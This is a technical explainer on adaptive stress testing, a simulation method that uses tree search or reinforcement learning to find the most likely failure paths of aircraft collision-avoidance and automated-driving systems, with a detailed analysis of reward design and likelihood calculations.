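# Adaptive stress testing: searching for the likeliest failure of an autonomous system

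## Why failures of safe systems are hard to find in simulation

Adaptive stress testing (AST) is a method for finding, in simulation, the most likely way for a safety-critical system to fail. A search algorithm controls the chance events around the system, such as the movements of other aircraft or sensor errors, and looks for the most probable sequence that ends in an accident. Its inventors built it for software that tells airline pilots how to avoid a mid-air collision, and researchers later applied it to automated driving.

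If an oncoming car on a two-lane road swerves into an automated car's lane at the last moment, the two may collide however the automated car brakes or steers. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) uses this case to explain why the mere existence of a failure is of little interest, because in many domains failures "can almost always be reached". A tester who can move the other traffic at will can make any car crash, however well it drives, so the car's designer needs to know which crashes are likely.

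Published tests of driving software often produce collisions caused by the surrounding vehicles. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, cite a manual analysis that attributed 151 of 192 accidents from AV-Fuzzer to the surrounding vehicles, which the tool steers to provoke collisions. All 1,109 accidents from another method, which placed the other vehicles at random and ran them at constant speed, were also attributed to those vehicles. Li and colleagues want testers to use only situations that the car could in principle handle. AST instead ranks failures by their probability. The two criteria can disagree, since a mistake that human drivers make every day may still leave an automated car unable to avoid a collision.

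### The parts of a simulated test

The *system under test* is the controller or software whose failures the tester wants to find, such as a driving policy. The *simulator* is the program that runs this system with a model of its surroundings, one time step at a time. At each step, the system receives an observation and acts on it. The surroundings then change, partly in response to the action and partly by chance.

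A *disturbance* is any chance quantity that the tester may set, such as a gust of wind, a pedestrian's acceleration, or an error in a distance reading. A *disturbance model* is a probability distribution over disturbances in normal operation. Engineers build it from expert knowledge or fit it to recorded data. The *failure event* is the set of simulator states that count as failure. For aircraft, it is usually a near mid-air collision (NMAC), in which two aircraft are simultaneously less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically.

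A *path* is the sequence of states and disturbances in one complete run of the simulation. Its *path likelihood* is the product of the probabilities of its disturbances, or of their probability densities if the disturbances are continuous. Multiplying them assumes that each disturbance depends only on the simulator's current state, and Lee and colleagues make that assumption explicitly. The *most likely failure path* is the one with the highest likelihood among all paths that end in the failure event.

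Made-up numbers can illustrate the ranking. Suppose that an oncoming driver swerves across the line at the critical moment once in ten million encounters, and that the car under test would hit a pedestrian if four mild events, each with a chance of one in twenty, happened in successive steps. For example, a sensor reading might arrive slightly late, and the pedestrian might then speed up a little in each of the next three steps. Ignoring the ordinary steps in both paths, the second path has a likelihood of 1 in 160,000, about sixty times that of the swerve. It is also the path that an engineer can do something about, although a higher likelihood doesn't guarantee that.

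AST treats the system under test as a *black box*, which means the tester supplies inputs and observes outputs without using any information about the system's internals. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, count a system as a black box if its model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. By that definition, a neural network with billions of parameters is a black box even to the developers who trained it and can inspect every weight. As Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* points out, the approach also lets a company have outsiders test its product without showing them how it works. The tester still needs some access to the simulator, at least enough to influence the disturbances, learn how probable they were, and find out whether a failure occurred.

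### What direct Monte Carlo costs

The simplest way to look for failures is *direct Monte Carlo*. The tester draws every disturbance from the disturbance model, runs the simulation to the end, records whether the system failed, and repeats. This method needs no search algorithm, and the share of runs that fail is an unbiased estimate of the failure probability. But the safer the system is, the more runs it takes on average to find a failure.

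If each run fails with probability p, then n independent runs all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. At a failure probability of one in a million, a tester who makes a million runs has a 37% chance of seeing no failure. Reducing that chance to 5% takes n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) runs, which is about 3/p when p is small. Here that is about three million runs, which would take one processor nearly a year at ten seconds of computing per run. If the developers then make failures ten times less likely, the tester needs ten times as many runs.

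Estimating the failure probability takes more simulation runs than finding one failure. The relative standard error of the estimate, meaning its typical error as a fraction of the probability, is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of failures seen. In the chapter *Policy Validation* of their textbook *Algorithms for Decision Making*, Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray (2022) simulate a collision avoidance policy for two aircraft 10,000 times and get three collisions. Their relative standard error is 0.578, and the usual formula for a 95% confidence interval gives a lower limit below zero, which is impossible for a probability. Reducing the relative standard error to 10% would take about a hundred collisions. If a system fails once in a million runs, seeing that many failures would take about a hundred million runs.

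Testing cars on ordinary roads presents the same difficulty. Liu and Feng (2024) write in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that evaluating an automated vehicle in natural traffic takes hundreds of millions of miles. Li and colleagues cite a figure of over 11 billion miles for demonstrating safety at 95% significance and 80% statistical power. Both distances are far more than a developer could drive for each new version of the software.

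Checking every possible path is also impractical, because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of time steps. If a pedestrian can choose among only five accelerations at each of twenty steps, there are 5^20 paths, or about 95 trillion. If a sensor error can also take five values at each step, there are about 9 × 10^27. In most simulators the disturbances are continuous, so even these counts are too low.

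The number of runs that direct Monte Carlo needs depends only on p, but this growth helps explain why p is so small. If an accident requires six particular disturbances in a row, and each has a one in ten chance, the chance of all six is one in a million. A tester who could tell after each step whether the situation had moved closer to an accident would need only about ten trials per step, or sixty in total, while blind sampling needs millions of complete runs. Real simulators rarely give such a clear signal, but a rough substitute is the *miss distance*, which measures how close a run without failure came to failing.

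Importance sampling is a well-established improvement on direct Monte Carlo. It draws disturbances from an altered distribution that makes failures more common, then weights the results to correct for the change. Lee and colleagues accept that it finds rare events faster, but criticize it for not using the step-by-step structure of the problem.

### Proof, falsification and the likeliest failure

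Formal verification offers the strongest guarantee. The analyst writes a mathematical model of the system and either checks all of its states and paths by computer (model checking) or derives the safety property as a theorem (theorem proving). If this succeeds, the model contains no failures, which no number of uneventful simulations could establish. But exhaustive methods struggle with large or continuous state spaces, so analysts simplify the model or verify only one part of the system. Corso and colleagues note that formal methods can handle small neural networks but generally not large ones. In the case of the swerving car, the property "never collides" is also false, so no method can prove it. Analysts can only prove a narrower property that includes assumptions about how other drivers behave.

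*Falsification* searches for a counterexample instead of a proof. A counterexample is any path on which the system violates its safety requirement. Many falsification tools use a score called robustness, which measures how far a run stayed from a violation. A run in which two aircraft keep well apart has a high score, a close call has a score just above zero, and a violation has a negative one. An optimiser then searches for disturbances that make the score as low as possible. Simulated annealing, for example, makes random changes to the disturbances and mostly keeps those that lower the score. Falsification scales to much larger systems than proof does. It also works without a disturbance model, which is a considerable advantage when nobody knows the true probabilities. But because the optimiser looks for the worst violation, the one it finds may depend on absurd behaviour by the other traffic,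 unless someone adds constraints to forbid it.

AST searches for the most likely path to failure, a task that Corso and colleagues call most-likely failure analysis. They place it between falsification and estimating the probability of failure. If x is a sequence of disturbances and p(x) is its likelihood, falsification means finding any x that leads to failure, and most-likely failure analysis means finding the failing x with the largest p(x). The third task is to estimate the total probability of all failing paths, which cannot be determined from the most likely path alone.

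*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) gives two uses for the likeliest failure. Its likelihood is an upper bound on the likelihood of any single failure path, and the path may expose a weakness that engineers can repair. Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray suggest playing the path back and judging whether it merits concern. A wildly implausible path increases confidence in the system, while a plausible one might lead the designers to allow stronger avoidance manoeuvres, for example, or to decide against deployment.

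Both uses depend on the search finding the most likely failure, or one nearly as likely, so a reassuring result from a poor search is little evidence of safety. Koren and colleagues write that AST is "not a silver bullet", because it needs accurate models of everyone in the scenario and may settle on a failure that is only the most likely among similar ones.

### Decision processes and learning by trial

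AST uses the theory of sequential decisions. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) models step-by-step choice with a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward for each action in each state. For example, a robot might have to cross a slippery warehouse floor to reach its charger. The state is its position and speed, and the action is a command to the wheels. Because the floor is slippery, the same command may move the robot to different places. The robot loses a point for every second on the way and gains a hundred at the charger. The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. A solution to an MDP is a policy that assigns an action to every state and maximizes the expected sum of rewards over the whole run, so it may accept a loss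 now for a larger gain later.

*Reinforcement learning* is a family of methods for finding such a policy by trial and error. The learner tries actions, for instance in a simulator, and records what follows, so it does not need to be given the transition probabilities. Many of these methods estimate how much total reward will follow from a given action in a given state, and correct the estimate after each trial. They must also divide their trials between actions that have done well so far and actions they have hardly tried. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) does this by growing a tree of possible choices and spending more simulations on the promising branches. Deep reinforcement learning (DRL) trains a neural network to choose the actions.

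In AST, the learner is an adversary called the *search agent*, and the system under test is left unmodified. The agent's actions are disturbances, and its reward favours reaching the failure event through likely disturbances.

### Origin and present place

*Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, by Lee, Kochenderfer and three colleagues from Carnegie Mellon University's Silicon Valley campus, Stanford University, NASA's Ames Research Center and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, presented the method in 2015. The method was meant for testing ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was developing to replace the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), in service since 1993. Such a system advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Nobody expected ACAS X to prevent every near mid-air collision (NMAC), because sensors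 are noisy, pilots take time to respond, and a system that raised the alarm at every distant aircraft would be useless. The developers still wanted to know what the remaining NMACs looked like.

The existing tools answered that question poorly. Analysts had applied model checking and an automated theorem prover to ACAS X, but these white-box methods, which work from a system's internals, generally had to use simplified versions of it. For TCAS, analysts had swept through a family of head-on encounters described by a few parameters. This could find near mid-air collisions (NMACs) only within that family, and gave little indication of how likely they were. Direct sampling from a statistical model of the airspace gave the likelihoods but produced very few NMACs. A set of 1.5 million simulated encounters was enough to compare the overall risk of ACAS X and TCAS, but the developers of adaptive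 stress testing judged that collecting a useful set of NMAC examples would take an extremely large number of runs. They instead used Monte Carlo tree search on an ACAS X prototype supplied by the FAA, which found NMACs more effectively than direct Monte Carlo sampling. In 2018 Koren, Alsaif, Lee and Kochenderfer extended the method to automated driving, using both deep reinforcement learning and tree search.

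Corso and colleagues' survey classes AST as an approach to most-likely failure analysis and describes it by how it scores each step of a run. That classification is fair, because AST is a way of posing the problem, which several search algorithms can solve. Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray present the same idea under adversarial analysis. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues that MIT Press announced for November 2026, covers falsification and the estimation of failure probability before formal methods. The Stanford course *Validation of Safety Critical Systems* follows the same order. In that division, the search for the likeliest failure fits best under falsification, as a stricter version of it.

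Kochenderfer is an author of the 2015 paper, the survey and both textbooks, so the standard account of where AST belongs comes largely from its inventors. Work by other groups describes the method in similar terms. *ROBOGATE* (2026), which tests robot control policies before deployment, calls AST effective for autonomous driving but adds that it looks for sequences of events over time, whereas some failures depend on fixed conditions. For example, a robot may drop a part because the part was too slippery from the start, with no chain of disturbances for AST to find.

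## How the search is written as a Markov decision process

Lee and colleagues state the search for the most likely failure path as an optimization problem. Let x_t be the disturbance at time step t, let s_t be the state of the simulator at that step, and let p(x_t | s_t) be the probability that the disturbance model gives to x_t in that state. If a run ends after n steps and E is the failure event, the problem is to

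maximize p(x_0 | s_0) × p(x_1 | s_1) × … × p(x_(n−1) | s_(n−1)), subject to s_n ∈ E.

The starting state s_0 is the same throughout a search, so the product doesn't include the probability of starting there. The answer is the most likely failure from that state.

A small example makes it possible to check everything by hand. A pedestrian walks near a car for three time steps. At each step the pedestrian either holds course (H), with probability 0.9, or steps toward the car (T), with probability 0.1. Two steps toward the car in a row cause a collision, which ends the run. Seven different runs are possible:

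| Path | Outcome | Path likelihood | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| TT | collision after two steps | 0.01 | −4.61 |
| HTT | collision after three steps | 0.009 | −4.71 |
| HHH | no collision | 0.729 | −0.32 |
| HHT, HTH, THH | no collision | 0.081 each | −2.51 each |
| THT | no collision | 0.009 | −4.71 |

The most likely failure path is TT. In this example, it can be found by listing every path, but a real simulator has far too many to list. Writing the problem as a Markov decision process (MDP) lets a learning algorithm build a likely failure path one disturbance at a time.

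### State, action and transition

The *state* of the decision process is the state of the simulator, which includes both the system under test and its surroundings. In the example, the state has to record how many steps have passed and whether the pedestrian's last move was toward the car. If it left out the last move, the same step toward the car would sometimes cause a collision and sometimes not, and the Markov assumption would fail.

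The *action* is the disturbance. The system under test also acts (the car brakes, the collision avoidance software issues an advisory), but its responses are part of the simulator's transition from one state to the next, and the search agent can influence them only through the disturbances. The symbol *a* is easy to misread because papers on driving use it for the disturbance, which is the agent's action, whereas Lee and colleagues use it for the action of the system under test.

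The *transition* is one time step of the simulator, which Corso and colleagues write as s_(t+1) = f(s_t, x_t). In an ordinary simulation the disturbance is random, so the next state is too. In AST the agent chooses the disturbance, which together with the current state fully determines the next state. The agent can send the pedestrian toward the car at every step of every run, although the disturbance model gives that move a probability of only 0.1. Because the probability no longer determines how often a disturbance occurs, the reward has to account for it by penalizing unlikely disturbances.

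The agent needs three functions from the simulator: one to reset it to the starting state, one to advance it by a step, and one to check whether the run is over. The step function also returns the probability of the disturbance, whether the failure event has occurred, and usually a miss distance. If the simulator's state is hidden, the list of disturbances so far can serve as the state, and a tree search can choose seeds for the random number generator instead of choosing the disturbances directly.

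### Three versions of the reward

Reinforcement learning maximizes a sum of rewards, but the objective of AST is a product of probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, because log(ab) = log a + log b. For the path TT, ln 0.1 + ln 0.1 ≈ −2.303 − 2.303 ≈ −4.61, which is ln 0.01. Since the logarithm increases with its argument, the path with the largest product also has the largest sum of logs. Logs also keep very small probabilities from being rounded to zero. If a path has 400 disturbances, each with probability 0.1, the product is 10^−400, which a computer using standard 64-bit numbers rounds to zero, while the logs add up to about −921.

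Published versions of the reward differ, but each has one case for a run that ends in failure, one for a run that ends without failure, and one for every step before the end.

| Situation | Lee and colleagues, 2015 | Lee and colleagues, later version | Koren and colleagues, general form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run has ended in the failure event | 0 | R_E, a constant of zero or more | 0 |
| Run has ended without failure | −∞ | −d, where d is the miss distance | −α − β f(s) |
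| Run is still going | log-probability of the transition | log-likelihood of the disturbance | −g(x) − η h(s) |

Under the 2015 reward, a failing path's total equals its log-likelihood, and any other path's total is minus infinity. In the example, TT gets −4.61, HTT gets −4.71, and the other five paths get −∞. The most likely failure path therefore has the highest total, and the reward has no parameters to tune.

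If every run without a failure receives −∞, a run in which two aircraft narrowly miss each other scores the same as one in which they never come close, so the search is little better than direct Monte Carlo until it finds its first failure. Lee and colleagues recognized this in 2015, and in all their ACAS X experiments they replaced −∞ with a large negative reward that depends on the distance between the aircraft at their closest point. Koren and colleagues later listed the aircraft example as having an infinite penalty and no heuristics, which matches the theoretical reward but not the one used in the experiments.

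The later version makes the miss distance d part of the definition and adds R_E, a bonus for reaching the failure event. All failures earn the same bonus, however severe. Lee and colleagues allow the tester to replace −d with a large negative constant if no measure of closeness is available, but they expect the search to be much slower without such a measure.

In the general form, α is a large fixed penalty for ending a run without a failure, and f(s) is an optional heuristic such as the final distance between pedestrian and car. The penalty for a disturbance is g(x), and h(s) is an optional heuristic that applies at every step. The coefficients β and η weight f(s) and h(s), respectively.

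Some printed versions of this formula contain sign errors. Koren and colleagues recommend making g proportional to log P, but the minus sign in front of g then makes the reward −log P, which is larger for less likely disturbances. In the pedestrian example, the reward would be 4.71 for HTT and only 4.61 for TT, so the agent would settle on the less likely collision. They also give α as −100,000 for a pedestrian crossing, which, taken literally, turns the penalty into a bonus. Their explanation in words is correct, and the formula works if g is the *negative* log-probability and α and β are positive. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) also has −log P. The signs are consistent in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020), where the reward is 0 for a failure, log p for each earlier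 step, and −α − β × Dist for a run that ends without a failure.

The 2020 formula by Koren and Kochenderfer pairs each disturbance with the state it produces, and gives a reward of zero whenever that state is a failure. Read literally, the formula gives no penalty for the disturbance that causes the failure. The total penalty for TT would be 2.30 instead of 4.61, and a path that is ordinary until a one-in-a-million disturbance at the last step would have almost no penalty. Lee and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the final reward separately, after penalizing every disturbance.

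The per-step heuristic h(s) also applies to failing paths, so it can change their order, unlike the final heuristic f(s), which applies only to runs without a failure. Suppose a tester who wants to keep the car moving gives a bonus of 0.2 for every step. TT then totals −4.21 and HTT totals −4.11, so the less likely collision ranks first. A safer design rewards the change in some score from one state to the next. These rewards cancel along the path until only the first and last scores remain, so if all failure states have the same score, the order of the failing paths doesn't change.

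### How large the penalty must be

With a finite penalty in place of −∞, an uneventful run can score higher than a rare failure. In the example, the best failing path, TT, has a log-likelihood of −4.61. The uneventful path HHH scores −0.32 minus the penalty for not failing, so TT scores higher only if the penalty exceeds 4.61 − 0.32, or about 4.29. With a penalty of 3, HHH totals −3.32 and beats TT. An agent that has learned perfectly will then let the pedestrian walk straight on and report no collision, and its output will look the same as if the car were safe.

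In general, the penalty must exceed ln(p_safe / p_fail), where p_safe is the likelihood of the likeliest path without a failure and p_fail is that of the likeliest path with one. The tester doesn't know p_fail in advance, since the search is meant to find it. But a failure path that is ten times less likely raises the required penalty by only 2.30. If the disturbances have probabilities rather than probability densities, a penalty of 100 is enough for any failure path with a likelihood above about 4 × 10^−44.

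The published penalties are far larger than that. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019), the driving study first presented in 2018, sets a penalty of 10,000 for a run without a collision, plus 1,000 times the final distance between pedestrian and car. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) makes both values ten times as large. For a cart balancing a pole, Koren and colleagues set α to 10,000 and β to 1,000. A penalty of 10,000 is more than enough, since it outweighs a likelihood ratio of about 10^4,343.

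The pedestrian example helps explain why the weight on the distance is so large. Let the miss distance be the number of steps toward the car that a run still lacked, which is two for HHH and one for HHT. Moving from HHH to HHT brings the run one step closer to a collision but lowers its log-likelihood by ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20. If β is below 2.20, HHH still has the higher total reward, and the distance term fails to steer the agent toward the car. Koren and Kochenderfer make the general point in their 2020 paper that a mature system fails only after a series of unlikely disturbances, so a reward for likely ones can lead the agent away from failures. A heuristic has to outweigh the loss in likelihood at every stage of the approach, which is a stronger requirement than giving the failure itself a higher total reward than a safe run.

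In the later reward of Lee and colleagues, the penalty is just the miss distance, so the choice of units matters. Two aircraft that avoid a near mid-air collision (NMAC) have, by definition, a miss distance of at least 100 if the simulator measures it in feet, and a penalty that large outweighs a likelihood ratio of 10^43. In kilometres, the same distance is 0.03, and unless R_E makes up the difference, the agent would earn more reward by flying the aircraft past each other. In the pedestrian example, with miss distance counted in steps, R_E has to be above 2.29.

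Very large penalties do no harm to the mathematics, but they can slow learning in practice. TT and HTT differ by 0.11 in log-likelihood. A learner estimating returns on a scale of 100,000 may take a long time to detect such a difference, particularly while only some of its runs end in failure. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* treats it as intended that, with α and β very large, the search first finds a failure and then improves its likelihood.

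### When the reward and the objective agree

Lee and colleagues give a short derivation to show that maximizing the reward also maximizes the path likelihood. They start from the sum of rewards along a path, which is

Σ log p(x_t | s_t) + (R_E if the run fails, −d if it does not).

In the last line of the derivation, the paper replaces the sum of logs with the product of the probabilities and leaves the second part unchanged. It sets the new expression equal to the old one, citing the convexity of the logarithm as justification.

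The logarithm is in fact concave, but the argument needs only monotonicity, meaning that a larger number always has a larger logarithm. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) more carefully calls the sum of log-probabilities equivalent to the product of probabilities "under maximization". But monotonicity doesn't justify the last line either, because the sum of logs is only one part of the expression. To undo the logarithm correctly, the exponential must be applied to the whole expression, which gives the path likelihood *multiplied* by e^(R_E) or e^(−d).

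In the pedestrian example, with R_E = 0 and a fixed penalty of 3, the actual reward and the last line of the derivation give different best paths. The actual reward totals −3.32 for HHH and −4.61 for TT, so HHH is best. The last line gives 0.729 − 3 = −2.27 for HHH and 0.01 for TT, so TT is best. The last line also implies that a penalty of 1 is always enough, since no product of probabilities can exceed 1. In fact, the required penalty has no upper limit, because the log-likelihood of a failure decreases without bound as the failure becomes rarer.

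The last line describes a usable objective, but not the one in the reward. Corso and colleagues list it among the cost functions for this kind of search. If c(x) measures how safe a run was, with low values for failures, the search can minimize c(x) − λp(x), where λ is a weight chosen by the user. They also give a piecewise version that uses c(x) for runs without a failure and −p(x) for runs with one. If c is never negative for a safe run, the piecewise version ranks every failure ahead of every safe run and orders the failures by likelihood, so it needs no penalty. Stanford AI Lab calls the piecewise version ideal and says the weighted version may be easier to optimize.

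Both use p rather than log p, which is a weakness for long paths. If one failing path has a likelihood of 10^−17 and another 10^−18, their costs differ by less than 10^−17, which is too small a difference for almost any optimizer to use. Their logs differ by 2.30, so the logarithmic reward gives a usable difference between rare failures, but it needs a penalty that grows with their rarity.

So the claim of Lee and colleagues is correct under two conditions. The gap between R_E and −d must be large enough, which they mention, and there must be no *discounting*. Many reinforcement learning algorithms multiply the reward at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1, so later rewards count for less. Lee and colleagues set γ to 1 for this reason. With γ = 0.95 in the pedestrian example, TT totals −4.49 and HTT totals −4.37. The agent then prefers the less likely collision,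 because waiting one step reduces the penalty for the two unlikely moves.

At γ = 0.99, the value used in both papers by Koren and Kochenderfer, the example still gives the right answer, but real runs are longer. Runs in the 2019 paper last up to 50 steps, so the final disturbance has 61% of the weight of the first. In the hardest scenario of the 2020 paper, with 100 steps, it has 37%. The agent therefore receives a smaller penalty for unlikely disturbances if it puts them late in the run. If the program keeps every failing path it finds and ranks them by their undiscounted totals, this affects only which paths the agent explores. If the program relies on the trained policy alone, discounting also affects which failure it reports as the likeliest.

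The third condition, which Koren and Kochenderfer state as a requirement in 2019, is that nothing in the simulation may be random except what the agent controls. This matters because reinforcement learning maximizes the *expected* total, averaged over any remaining randomness. Suppose one sequence of disturbances has a likelihood of 0.01 and leads to a collision in half of the runs, depending on noise the agent doesn't control. Another has a likelihood of 0.001 and always leads to a collision. The first produces a collision with probability 0.005, five times as often as the second. But with a penalty of 100, its expected total is −4.6 − 50 = −54.6, against −6.9 for the second. The agent will choose the rarer collision because it is more dependable, and a larger penalty widens the gap between the totals. With an infinite penalty, any sequence that sometimes fails to cause a collision has an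 expected total of −∞.

A driving policy that draws its own random numbers would break this condition. The tester then has to hold those draws fixed or let the agent choose them as additional disturbances, with their own probabilities.

### Densities are not probabilities

In the pedestrian example, each disturbance has an actual probability. When disturbances are continuous, any exact acceleration has probability zero, so the disturbance model supplies a probability *density* instead. Multiplying the density by the width of a small interval gives the approximate probability of landing in that interval. The AST formulas keep the same form with densities, but some of the reasoning about likelihood no longer holds.

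A probability density can exceed 1, so its logarithm can be positive. A Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01 has a peak density of 1 / (0.01 × √(2π)), or about 40, and the natural logarithm of 40 is 3.69. If a pedestrian's sideways acceleration, in metres per second squared, has this distribution, then every step on which the acceleration takes its most likely value adds about 3.69 to the agent's total reward. The agent therefore gains by delaying the failure.

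This bonus depends entirely on the unit of measurement. In centimetres per second squared, the same distribution has a standard deviation of 1 and a peak density of 0.40, whose logarithm is −0.92. If two failing paths involve the same pedestrian, car and collision, and differ only in that one starts with ten extra quiet steps, the longer path's total is about 37 higher than the shorter one's when the unit is metres, but about 9 lower when it is centimetres.

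True probabilities can be compared even when the sequences have different lengths. The chance that a run begins with two steps toward the car, TT, is 0.01, and the chance that it begins with HTT is 0.009. A density over two accelerations has different units from a density over three, so comparing them is like comparing an area with a volume.

The effect is large in realistic models. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues disturb the two components of a pedestrian's acceleration and four sensor readings at every step, with a spread of 0.01 for one component of the acceleration and 0.1 for everything else. If these are standard deviations, the density of a completely ordinary step is about 40,000, and its logarithm is 10.6. A run of 100 such steps would total 1,060, while a run that ended in a collision after 40 steps could total at most 424. The penalty for not failing would have to be over 600 just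 to offset the difference in length, and larger still to offset the rarity of the collision. The penalty of 10,000 that they use would still suffice, but the penalty of 100 that works for true probabilities would not.

The published results for aircraft need the same caution. Lee and colleagues report a density for each NMAC they describe, ranging from 1.7 × 10^−19 to 2.7 × 10^−4. In one encounter between two aircraft, the NMAC occurs after 36 seconds with a density of 5.3 × 10^−18. In another, with three aircraft, it occurs after 38 seconds with a density of 5.8 × 10^−7. The second density is about a hundred billion times the first, but this ratio doesn't measure how much likelier the second accident is, because the two paths involve different numbers of pilots' commands, and the starting positions come from different models and don't count toward the density. Even two encounters of equal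 length may have different numbers of random components, because a pilot obeying an advisory in this simulator follows a fixed vertical response instead of a random vertical command.

In 2015 Lee and colleagues called the number a "likelihood metric" and described it as a relative measure, and they later described it as unnormalized. That is reasonable for comparing paths with the same length and the same random components, but in places they also compare paths of different lengths. For instance, they say that an NMAC after 40 seconds, with a density of 1.5 × 10^−9, is more likely according to their model than one after 50 seconds, with a density of 2.2 × 10^−14. That may be true, but we can't tell from the densities alone, because the second is a product that includes ten more seconds of commands.

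Even at equal length, the likeliest failure in a continuous model can depend on the variables used to describe it. Suppose that a pedestrian crosses a road at a constant speed, and that every speed between 1 and 2 metres per second is equally likely. All crossings then have the same density when described by speed, but when they are described by duration, the fastest has four times the density of the slowest, because a given range of speeds corresponds to a narrower range of times at the fast end. Any range of crossings has the same probability under both descriptions, but only the description by duration has a single most likely crossing. A tester who reports the likeliest failure of a continuous model should therefore also report which variables the density refers to.

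### The Mahalanobis distance as a substitute

The driving papers use the *Mahalanobis distance*, M, in place of log-densities. For a single variable, M is the number of standard deviations between a disturbance and its mean. For several variables, it is the corresponding distance adjusted for their different spreads and the correlations between them. The reward at each step is −M in the 2019 and 2020 papers by Koren and Kochenderfer, and −log(1 + M) in the paper by Koren, Alsaif and colleagues.

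This choice has real advantages. M doesn't depend on the units. It is zero for a perfectly ordinary disturbance and positive for any other, so the agent can't collect a bonus by making the run longer. Within a single time step it also puts disturbances in the right order, because for a Gaussian distribution

log p(x) = −½M² − constant,

and a larger M always means a smaller density. The constant depends on the spreads and the number of variables but not on the disturbance.

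Adding up the rewards over time can rank paths differently from their log-likelihoods, because the rewards sum distances M while the log-likelihood sums terms in M squared. For example, two failing paths might each have two steps, with one standard Gaussian disturbance per step. The disturbances are 2 and 0 in the first path, and 1.2 and 1.2 in the second.

| Disturbances | Sum of M | Sum of ½M² | Log-likelihood |
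|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0 | 2.0 | 2.00 | −3.84 |
| 1.2, 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.44 | −3.28 |

An agent with the reward −M chooses the first path, because 2.0 is less than 2.4. But the second path has the higher true log-likelihood, with a density about 1.75 times that of the first. The two rewards rank disturbances at any one moment in the same order of likelihood, but rank these two paths differently.

Larger disturbances widen the gap. A path with one disturbance of five standard deviations and nine steps with none has a sum of M of 5. A path with ten disturbances of 0.6 each has a sum of 6, so the agent prefers the first, although its density is about 44,000 times lower. With the substitute, the agent therefore favours one violent swerve over a slow drift, which is unfortunate because designers can most easily dismiss a violent swerve as implausible.

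The reward −log(1 + M) penalizes large disturbances even more lightly relative to small ones. One disturbance of a hundred standard deviations gets a penalty of 4.6, while seven disturbances of one standard deviation get a total of 4.9. Under the Gaussian model, leaving out the constants, the penalties would be 5,000 and 3.5. Only a limit on the size of the disturbances could keep an agent trained with this reward from using absurdly large ones.

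The substitute also changes the penalty for noise. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues observe that tree search leaves small amounts of sensor noise in its paths, which add up over a long run and lower the path's score. Their reward exaggerates this effect if the noise is small in standard deviations and understates it if the noise is large. At M = 0.1 the penalty is 0.095 per step, where the Gaussian model would give 0.005. But with six disturbances per step, a typical random draw has an M of about 2.4, for which the penalty is 1.2 and the Gaussian model would give 2.9. The reward is therefore an unreliable guide to how much likelier one algorithm's path is than another's.

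The term −M is, up to a constant, the exact log-likelihood under a disturbance model whose density falls off as e^(−M) instead of the Gaussian's e^(−M²/2). This model makes extreme disturbances much more common than a Gaussian does, and real drivers and sensors may well behave that way. A tester who believes they do can justify using −M, but should present it as the disturbance model and not as an approximation to a Gaussian. The term −log(1 + M) can't be justified this way, because it would correspond to a density proportional to 1 / (1 + M), which has an infinite total over an unbounded range and so isn't a probability distribution.

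If the disturbance model is meant to be Gaussian, −½M² can replace −M with no extra computation. Like −M, it doesn't depend on units and gives an ordinary step zero penalty. If the spreads stay fixed, it also ranks failing paths of equal length exactly as the true log-likelihood does.

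## Tree search when the simulator hides its state

In the decision process described so far, the search agent has access to the simulator's state at every step. Lee and colleagues didn't have this access when they tested ACAS X in 2015, because the prototype was a compiled binary with one function to start the software and one to advance it by a step. The software kept an internal memory between calls. They could clear this memory by restarting the software, but couldn't read it or set it to a chosen value.

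The memory affects the advice pilots receive. The software can't directly measure how fast the other aircraft is climbing, so it estimates the rate from a series of altitude readings, each rounded to 25 feet. Two encounters with identical positions and speeds at a given second can lead to different advisories if their earlier readings differed, so the process isn't Markov to an observer who can't see the memory.

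This is a problem for Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which tries one continuation from a situation and later returns to try another. A chess program can return to a position by setting up the pieces again. The tester couldn't restore an aircraft encounter to its state 20 seconds after the start, because part of that state was in memory the tester couldn't write to.

### Seeds in place of states

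This form of AST solves the problem by making the agent's action at each time step a seed, the starting number for a pseudorandom number generator. The generator's output looks random, but the same seed always gives the same sequence. The simulator sets its generator with the seed, draws the disturbance from the disturbance model, and moves to the next state. The agent doesn't see or set the disturbance. But if the generator is the only source of randomness, the list of seeds used so far determines everything that has happened, including the contents of the hidden memory.

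Suppose a run used the seeds 17, 52 and 8 in its first three steps. To try a different third seed, the agent resets the simulator and steps with 17 and then 52, which restores the hidden memory to what it was after two steps. The agent can then step with a new seed. The search algorithm uses the list (17, 52) as the state.

Lee and colleagues call a simulator that works this way a *seed-action simulator*. Initialize resets the simulator, Step advances it, and IsTerminal checks whether the run has ended. Step takes a seed instead of a disturbance, and returns the disturbance's likelihood, whether a failure occurred, and the miss distance.

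Step evaluates the failure event and the miss distance before it advances the simulation, so both describe the state before the update. The algorithm therefore calls Step once more after a run ends to check the final state.

Large simulators often have many components that each store their own data. Saving the complete state would mean collecting data from all of them, whereas setting one global seed is usually easy.

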